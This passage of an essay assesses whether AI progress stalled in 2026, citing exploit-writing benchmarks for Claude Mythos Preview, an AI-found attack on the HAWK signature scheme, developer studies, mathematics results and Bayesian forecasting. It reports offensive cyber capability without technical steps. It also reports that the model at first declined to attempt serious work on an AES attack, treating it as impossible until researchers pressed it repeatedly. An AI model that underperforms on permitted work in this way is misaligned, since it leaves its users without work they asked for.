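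People missed that flaw for decades, but this doesn't prove that older models would have missed it. Several tests compare Mythos Preview directly with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time. Carlini and colleagues had both models write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and counted how many open-source programs each could take over completely. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two tests that university researchers built from flaws that developers had already fixed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

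| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs taken over completely | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Simulated network attacks finished, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the Firefox flaws. On ExploitBench, all the models in the main comparison used the same harness and had the same number of turns, so the harness can't explain the gap.

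Opus 4.6 clearly failed at this work. But a job counts as new to AI only if newer models do it dependably, and Mythos Preview was not very dependable. It exploited about half of the flaws in ExploitBench, with several tries at each, and only 17% of those in ExploitGym. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), ExploitGym's designers think only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws. That rate would be poor for writing payroll software, but an attacker may need only one success.

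The simulated network attack shows how a moderate improvement can produce a new ability. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The gain was 38%, but Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end in any attempt. The simulation had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the AI Security Institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

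The evidence of a leap is much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, had reportedly used several other AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Organisations with access to the model published a far larger number of serious vulnerabilities than before, but they were also searching harder, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. Finding flaws may therefore be something earlier models could already do and newer ones do better, while writing exploits for well-protected software is nearly new to AI.

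Even the exploits were partly a continuation of earlier progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an interval from 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model would have reached the same level around November 2026.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This counts against the view that models get better only at the jobs companies train them for. It counts less against Ruthenis's prediction of few gains beyond tasks that are easy to verify, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

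### Why few people saw the change

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared that attackers would use such a model before defenders had fixed the flaws it could find. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic first gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, Willison called it "a defanged Mythos" because it blocked security work. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

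An ordinary developer could therefore have tried every public model that spring without seeing one of the year's largest changes in capability. People who judge progress by the tools they can use can miss changes like this.

Some people with access could do work that was new to them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. These are anecdotes from the company that made the model, and they don't show how often such requests failed.

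Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, counts newly published flaws that would let a stranger break into a business system over the internet without a login or a click from anyone. The count rose from about 126 a quarter in 2025 to 617 in the third quarter of 2026. Saxe thinks this mostly means that defenders are finding more flaws, which is good only if they fix them before attackers can use them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their report, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. As with code review, AI sped up one stage of the work and left people with more to do at the next.

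### The attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods themselves, as well as in the programs that use them. One weakness was in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A large quantum computer could break most of the signature methods now in use, so the US standards agency NIST asked for new ones in 2022. HAWK was still a candidate after two years of expert review.

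Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude found, developed and checked a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Breaking a key with *n* bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ operations, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, its square root.

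For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A machine that needed one hour for the new attack would have needed about 7,700 years for the old one. Larger versions are still impractical to break. The designers could have restored HAWK's strength by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have removed much of its efficiency, which was its main attraction. The day after Anthropic published the attack, a cryptographer wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that HAWK had stood a real chance of becoming a standard but now very likely wouldn't. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no software had to change.

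The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The researcher mostly helped manage the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas. Several agents worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work.

Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so by its account this kind of work was new to AI. It was probably also new to the researcher. People have been breaking codes for centuries, but this particular attack was new. The comparison with older models is weaker than in software security, because Anthropic doesn't report giving an older model the same time and money, so the $100,000 may explain some of the result.

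Anthropic published a second, much more incremental result on the same day. The model sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10. The attack is still far too slow to use. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the same cryptographer calls the result a small addition to what people already knew.

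The AES work also shows that a user who gives up after the first answer could easily underestimate a model. At first, Mythos Preview made no serious attempt because it treated improvement as impossible. It kept looking for simple attacks or proposing an easier cipher until a researcher had told it several times to look for something worth publishing.

The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was far easier to check, because anyone could run the code against the small version and see whether it recovered the key.

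### Programming in unfamiliar languages

Quispe and Xu studied how often programmers use agents to work in languages they don't know, in a paper first circulated as *Coding Beyond Your Training*. Claude Code normally lists Claude as a co-author on its commits, so the researchers could find each developer's first public use of the tool. They followed 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and used 57 million changed files to work out which languages each person used each month.

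One study compared people who started using Claude Code between April and September 2025 with people who had not yet started but would do so in the following four months. Both groups already had access to chat assistants and autocomplete, so the comparison is specifically about agents.

In the month they started, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than the comparison group would suggest. Their earlier average was 0.9. They also took up 1.2 more languages that were missing from their records since January 2024, on top of the usual 0.3 a month. The increase in languages used fell to 1.2 the next month and 0.7 the month after, then faded towards zero.

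The earlier average of 0.9 languages is misleadingly low because it includes months in which a developer published no code. In months with some programming, the average was 2.9. A developer who went from an idle month to a normal one would gain about as many languages as the study found. Developers were also more active when they started using Claude Code, making about 35 extra commits in a month compared with the usual 11. The number of languages new to a developer is a better measure of new work. It rose by 0.7 instead of 1.2 among developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months.

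Several checks suggest that the remaining increase is real. About two-thirds of the rise in new languages remained after Quispe and Xu excluded any language in each person's first commit with Claude. They found no effect when they reran the analysis as if everyone had started using Claude a year earlier. Developers who had worked in few languages also took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range, as one would expect if agents were helping people work in unfamiliar languages.

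But these checks can't rule out that new projects led people to install Claude Code. For example, a developer who doesn't know Swift might start using an agent because they have decided to build an iPhone app in it. Quispe and Xu acknowledge this and describe their results as associations. The agent may still have made the app possible, but the data don't show what the developer would have done without it.

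Quispe and Xu's study is evidence that agents let people do work that is new to them. The Figma trial is stronger evidence because product managers got the AI tool at random, but it covered only one small design job. Neither study shows that each new model further expands the range of work people can do. Quispe and Xu measured the move from chat to agents, and their main group had started using Claude Code before Opus 4.5 came out.

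### A third of the best-known open problems in mathematics

Solving famous open problems in mathematics is clearly new to AI. In mid-2025, the news was that AI could match the best high-school students in a mathematics competition. At the end of that year, Gavin Leech, who wrote the editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, judged that AI was helping with research mathematics only by drawing new conclusions from known facts and techniques, though he added that most human mathematics probably fits the same description. A year later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers,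 which an Anthropic employee proved in November with the company's internal models.

### The objection that people already did this work

The claim is that new models open no new kinds of problem for the tools. That people were writing exploits, breaking ciphers, programming in Rust and proving theorems long before AI could has no bearing on it. If work counted as new only when no person had done it before, Kling's own examples of real novelty would fail too. Cookies, for instance, let a website recognise a returning customer, which shopkeepers had always been able to do.

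The objection is more serious if it is about what the world gains. If experts could have done the work anyway, AI may only have made it cheaper. But there are too few experts to do all of it, so making a job cheaper can decide whether anyone does it at all. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, written by a cryptographer, argues that too few people have studied the problems behind modern cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. The techniques behind the HAWK attack were already well known, yet reviewers had not found the attack in two years.

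A critic could also argue, along the lines of Leech's 2025 judgment, that AI only recombines what people have already worked out. The HAWK attack fits this description, and so do some of the mathematical results. In October OpenAI released a proof that rules out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a large region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) suggest in *On mass-produced math* that it contains few original ideas, since its main contribution is to make two existing methods work together. But Leech's description no longer fits all of AI's best work. Another October proof settled a major question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that question for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

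Originality and usefulness are separate matters. The HAWK attack used familiar ideas and very likely ended HAWK's chance of becoming a standard. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October proofs, though he expects some once people understand the ideas in them.

The three newest areas for AI are exploits, attacks on ciphers and proofs. A computer can often check the results in all three, and training has worked best on tasks like that. Progress in these areas therefore doesn't resolve O'Bryant's doubts about whether models can judge how maintainable code is. The three areas also have little to do with most people's work, like the PhD-level science questions in Lovely's article.

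## How a forecaster should weigh the impression of a plateau

A forecaster can treat a developer's remark that a new model feels incremental as evidence that progress has stalled. Its weight depends on how much more likely the developer would be to say this if progress had stalled than if it had not. If people would say it almost as often in both cases, it should hardly change a forecast.

### A worked example

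All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that capability has reached a plateau and an 80% chance that it is still growing quickly. A typical developer has a 90% chance of calling the latest model incremental during a plateau, and a 60% chance during fast progress. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance of a plateau once the forecaster has heard the remark:

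(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

A developer's remark that a new model is incremental should count for more if the developer tried the model on hard tasks that were still unsolved. During fast progress, the model would probably solve some of them, so this developer might have only a 20% chance of calling it incremental. Someone like Arnold Kling, who has no pressing project, would probably call it incremental however fast progress was.

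| Who calls the model incremental | Chance of saying so in a plateau | Chance during fast progress | Forecast of a plateau afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no hard tasks | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| A typical developer | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Someone with hard, unsolved tasks | 90% | 20% | 53% |

If ten typical developers said progress had plateaued and their opinions were independent, the forecast would jump to 94%. But the people a forecaster hears from are often alike, and may do similar jobs with the same cheap model and read the same posts about it.

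To allow for this, the forecaster could give even odds that the whole group's tasks are too easy to reveal progress. Even during fast progress, each member would have a 90% chance of calling the model incremental if the tasks are too easy, and a 30% chance if they are hard enough. The average is still 60%, so one report still raises the forecast to 27%. Ten unanimous reports raise it only to 33%, and a hundred would leave it there, because they would mainly be evidence that the group's tasks are easy. One report from a different kind of user would be more informative than those additional ninety.

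There is a case for starting below the 20% figure when forecasting capability over the next year. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that people kept predicting a wall from 2022 onward and AI never hit one, and claims that GPT-5 showed a plateau proved wrong within four months. The figure should be higher for forecasts that reach into the 2030s, because Wiblin also expects AI companies to be buying so many of the world's chips by 2030 that they can't keep expanding training at today's rate. For the question of whether people are using more new software, a forecaster should start well above 20%, because Demirer and colleagues found no increase.

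### Why people sense a plateau during fast progress

New models come out so often that each differs little from the last. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3 had both appeared within the previous week. By his count, the best model changed five times that month. At the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks a model can do grows by about half in two months, which few users would notice. Someone who came back after a year away would see the whole change at once, so it helps to ask people which older model they are comparing with.

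Many of the tasks that people use to compare models have also become too easy. The developer Sean Goedecke recalls that simple riddles about a ball in a box used to trip models up. He says that riddles now have to be more devious, and that they reveal less about the models. Drawing tests have the same problem. If one model draws a pelican with its feet on a bicycle's pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which model is better.

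People also differ in which models they use, and someone who pays a few dollars a day is hardly using the same technology as the heaviest users. Developers on OpenRouter have moved most of their work to cheaper models, while some people at the leading companies are spending more. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

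A reader whose job involves AI every day told Patel that rapid progress "is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-specified coding is a small fraction of the economy. On that view, the reader's report is accurate but is weak evidence about the work where models are improving fastest. Even a programmer with the best model may finish no more work if all of it has to wait for the same reviewers. METR's first trial also showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up.

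### Why reports of a leap can mislead

If a typical developer has a 60% chance of calling a model incremental during fast progress, the chance of reporting a leap is 40%, compared with 10% in a plateau. A report of a leap would therefore cut the forecast of a plateau from 20% to 6%, a bigger change than a report of incremental progress would make. But the 10% is probably too low, because people get excited about new things. If novelty led 30% of developers to report a leap even in a plateau, the same report would lower the forecast only to 16%.

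The effect of novelty is strongest where results are easy to admire. Soon after Gemini 3 Pro came out, Alderson wrote in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?* that the model's designs had finally crossed a quality threshold, and suspected that readers who tried it on their own products would be "blown away". Alderson may well have been right, and is right that the usual benchmarks don't measure taste in design. But Willison's raccoon game also seemed pretty good on the first day and turned out to play badly.

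Companies and enthusiasts also choose what to show. Wiblin examines a test in which Anthropic looked back at its researchers' decisions and asked whether Claude Mythos Preview would have suggested a better direction. AI models judged that it would have in 64% of the cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong, and in 20% of the cases where they thought they had chosen well.

A single release can mislead even a careful reader. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in three. Over the next two months the pace appeared to drop back, and in July Wiblin welcomed this as a sign that Mythos had not started a permanently faster trend. He suspected that the jump came from training an unusually large model. But in the autumn METR examined a longer record, which suggested that Anthropic's progress had sped up after all.

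Benchmarks don't fully solve the problem, because most of them set clear tasks that are easy to mark, and high scores on such tasks can overstate how well AI does office work. GDPval, an OpenAI test, sets well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though these graders were AI models. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, covers a month of work with thousands of messy files and competing demands. Fable 5 led that test too, but it met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks.

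### Whether AI will keep learning new kinds of work

People who accept that AI is improving often assume that it will get better at what it already does well and stay bad at the rest. Michael Dickens disputes this in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, August 2026). He argues that AI was basically useless five years earlier at most of the impressive things the best models can do now. It couldn't write working code until 2021, when it managed only short snippets. It has written code by itself only since 2025. In 2021 it couldn't reliably do arithmetic. In mid-2025 it could help with mathematics homework, and a year later it was settling century-old conjectures.

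Dickens writes that anyone who expects AI to keep improving without gaining new skills is therefore "making a strong prediction", and one that doesn't fit recent history. For the same reason, he is wary of projects that give AI the work it can do now and leave the rest to people, especially if they will take several years. In 2023 some people worked hard to become "LLM whisperers", who knew how to phrase requests so that models did better. Within a couple of years, models understood ordinary requests well enough to make that skill nearly worthless.

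Dickens puts the burden of proof on people who assume that AI's skills are fixed. He doesn't strongly predict that AI will gain new skills, and he says nobody can easily tell in which order they would come. If the best models failed twenty tasks a year ago and have since learned eight, a person who assumes fixed skills is predicting that models will learn none of the other twelve next year. If each of those twelve still had a 40% chance of being learned, independently of the others, the probability of models learning none would be about 0.2%.

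The best reply is that the twelve remaining tasks differ from the eight already learned. Companies presumably trained models first on work where feedback is quick and cheap, so the remaining tasks are disproportionately ones where it is slow or expensive. If each had an independent 5% chance of being learned in the next year, there would be a 54% chance that models would learn none of them. A forecaster could then reasonably assume no new skills that year.

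Wiblin supports this reply with evidence from AI agents running businesses, where the effects of a decision may take months to appear. The company Andon Labs put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's agent managed from day to day but did almost no long-term planning. New cafés often fail under human managers too, so how the agents lost money is stronger evidence than the loss itself.

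In an early-2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin recounts that a senior employee at an AI company had hoped that training models on checkable problems would also make them good at uncheckable ones. It hadn't, so the employee came to expect AGI later than before.

Patel answers that the learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for text and images of all kinds. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, then found them useful in many other fields. GPT-6 can't replace Patel's video editor, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3.

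Nobody has measured how much training on checkable work improves AI at other work, and Wiblin ranks this among the biggest open questions in forecasting AI. He says agents have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at running businesses, but he knows of no way to compare that with their progress in coding. A forecaster can use both arguments without settling the question. Dickens's argument is strong for any task whose results can be checked quickly and easily, and a forecast of no progress on such a task needs a specific reason. Past progress on other tasks is a weaker guide to how well AI will manage people or set strategy, so forecasts there should allow for both rapid gains and almost none.

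### How earlier forecasts turned out

Scored forecasts show how people who follow AI closely tend to go wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate a little in case progress was speeding up.

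Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. It succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. By early March, Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's January median and far below her revised guess. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks. Cotra also based her revision on more than the 12-hour estimate, which she thought too noisy to take literally. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. But those jobs were unusually well specified, and the January forecast may turn out to be more accurate for METR's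 own kind of task.

Cotra also predicted whether AI would be able to do ten particular tasks by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance each, and five harder ones about 20%. She scored the predictions, with help from two AI models, in an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task given an 80% chance | Status in August | Task given a 20% chance | Status in August |
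|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a simple plot | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a story game as good as an admired one | Not done |
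| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. The results fit the argument about feedback, since AI is well ahead in mathematics but still far from managing the wedding. She also says she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

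Some earlier forecasts were too high. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
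| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were too optimistic about bug fixing, the test most closely tied to ordinary software work, and expected more public concern than there was. Their biggest mistake was underestimating revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error, but Epoch AI thinks most of it came from the companies' extraordinary growth. Revenue measures real-world spending on AI, but not whether people use the software they make with it.

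The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that the quantities it had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

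By the autumn of 2026, most forecasting errors were underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it even more. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the leaders of AI companies. A forecaster who took what these leaders promised within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* projected.

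Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026. As late as July, Wiblin had said that a renaissance in AI mathematics "hasn't turned out to be the case, at least not yet".

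Todd blames many of his errors on splitting the difference. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Hedging this way is sensible, but it guarantees an error if either trend continues. He would have learned sooner which trend was right if he had given each its own probability and updated both as results arrived.

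### How Patel and Erdil read the same year

Patel was pessimistic about short-term progress in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and well into 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he announced that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

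One reason was METR's finding about Anthropic. Another was mathematics, which Patel treats as a preview of what will happen to AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models and can test this by experiment. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game. Patel answered that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

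Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. Erdil put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The main disagreement is about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Patel and Kokotajlo expect the loop to be powerful. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance of producing runaway progress in the next three years, because he finds the evidence so far insufficient. Neither METR's report nor the mathematics results show directly what happens once AI does all the research, so someone can accept all the evidence from 2026 and still agree with Erdil.

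METR's report led other forecasters to change their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration by November as the report implied. They now expect AI systems to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. They had lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in April 2026.

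Erdil is the more cautious of the two, but he doesn't expect a plateau either. In an earlier interview with Patel, he thought AGI was about three decades away. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Most people would consider both new kinds of work for AI. A developer who says that models only do the old jobs a little better disagrees with both Erdil and Patel.

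### A procedure for testing the claim

A forecaster should start by writing down which version of the claim is in question, because the same evidence can bear on one version much more than on another. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Similarly, a developer's complaint that a new model is no better at structuring code is evidence about judgment tasks, but it should barely affect a forecast of how many apps people will release.

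Next, the forecaster lists about twenty tasks that the best current model fails. The list should mix work that a program can check, such as moving an old application to a new language, with work that people must judge, such as reorganising code so that a colleague finds it easier to change. The judges shouldn't know which model did the work. Because results vary by chance, the model should attempt each task about five times, and the forecaster should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. If the standard is four successes out of five, a model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will pass 92% of the time, and one with a 50% chance will pass 19% of the time.

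At each major release, the forecaster gives the new model the same tasks in the same harness, with the same limits on time and cost. If the harness has changed, the forecaster should rerun the old model in the new one. Tasks should stay in the records after models learn to do them. Willison ran out of unsolved tasks in his collection, and someone who kept replacing solved tasks with unsolved ones would always have a list of failures, which could look like a plateau however fast models improved. New tasks are fine if the forecaster scores them separately.

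A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update on the results. For example, a new model might have an 80% chance of passing none of the twenty tasks in a plateau and a 10% chance during fast progress. Passing none would then raise the forecast of a plateau from 20% to 67%. If the chance of passing three or more were 5% in a plateau and 60% during fast progress, that result would cut the forecast from 20% to 2%. Either result would be much stronger evidence than a typical developer's impression.

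But a test like this covers only capability. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also asks people to predict revenue, uplift and public opinion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and coding uplift to a forecast that had relied on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers. For software and design, questions about what people release and use are more useful still:

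- By the end of June 2027, will a public model pass at least three of the twenty tasks?
- On METR's fixed research task, will people with the best public model of mid-2027 need less than half the time that people with Fable 5 need?
- Will new apps on Apple's App Store receive at least 20% more ratings in their first three months in 2027 than in 2026?
- Six months after release, will customers be using more than half of the features that the forecaster's own company ships in early 2027?

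Each question needs a probability, a date and a named source before the results come in. It also helps if someone other than the forecaster judges the outcome. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded its own ten forecasts from the previous year as two hits, three misses and five partial successes, and advised readers to treat the partial successes with suspicion.
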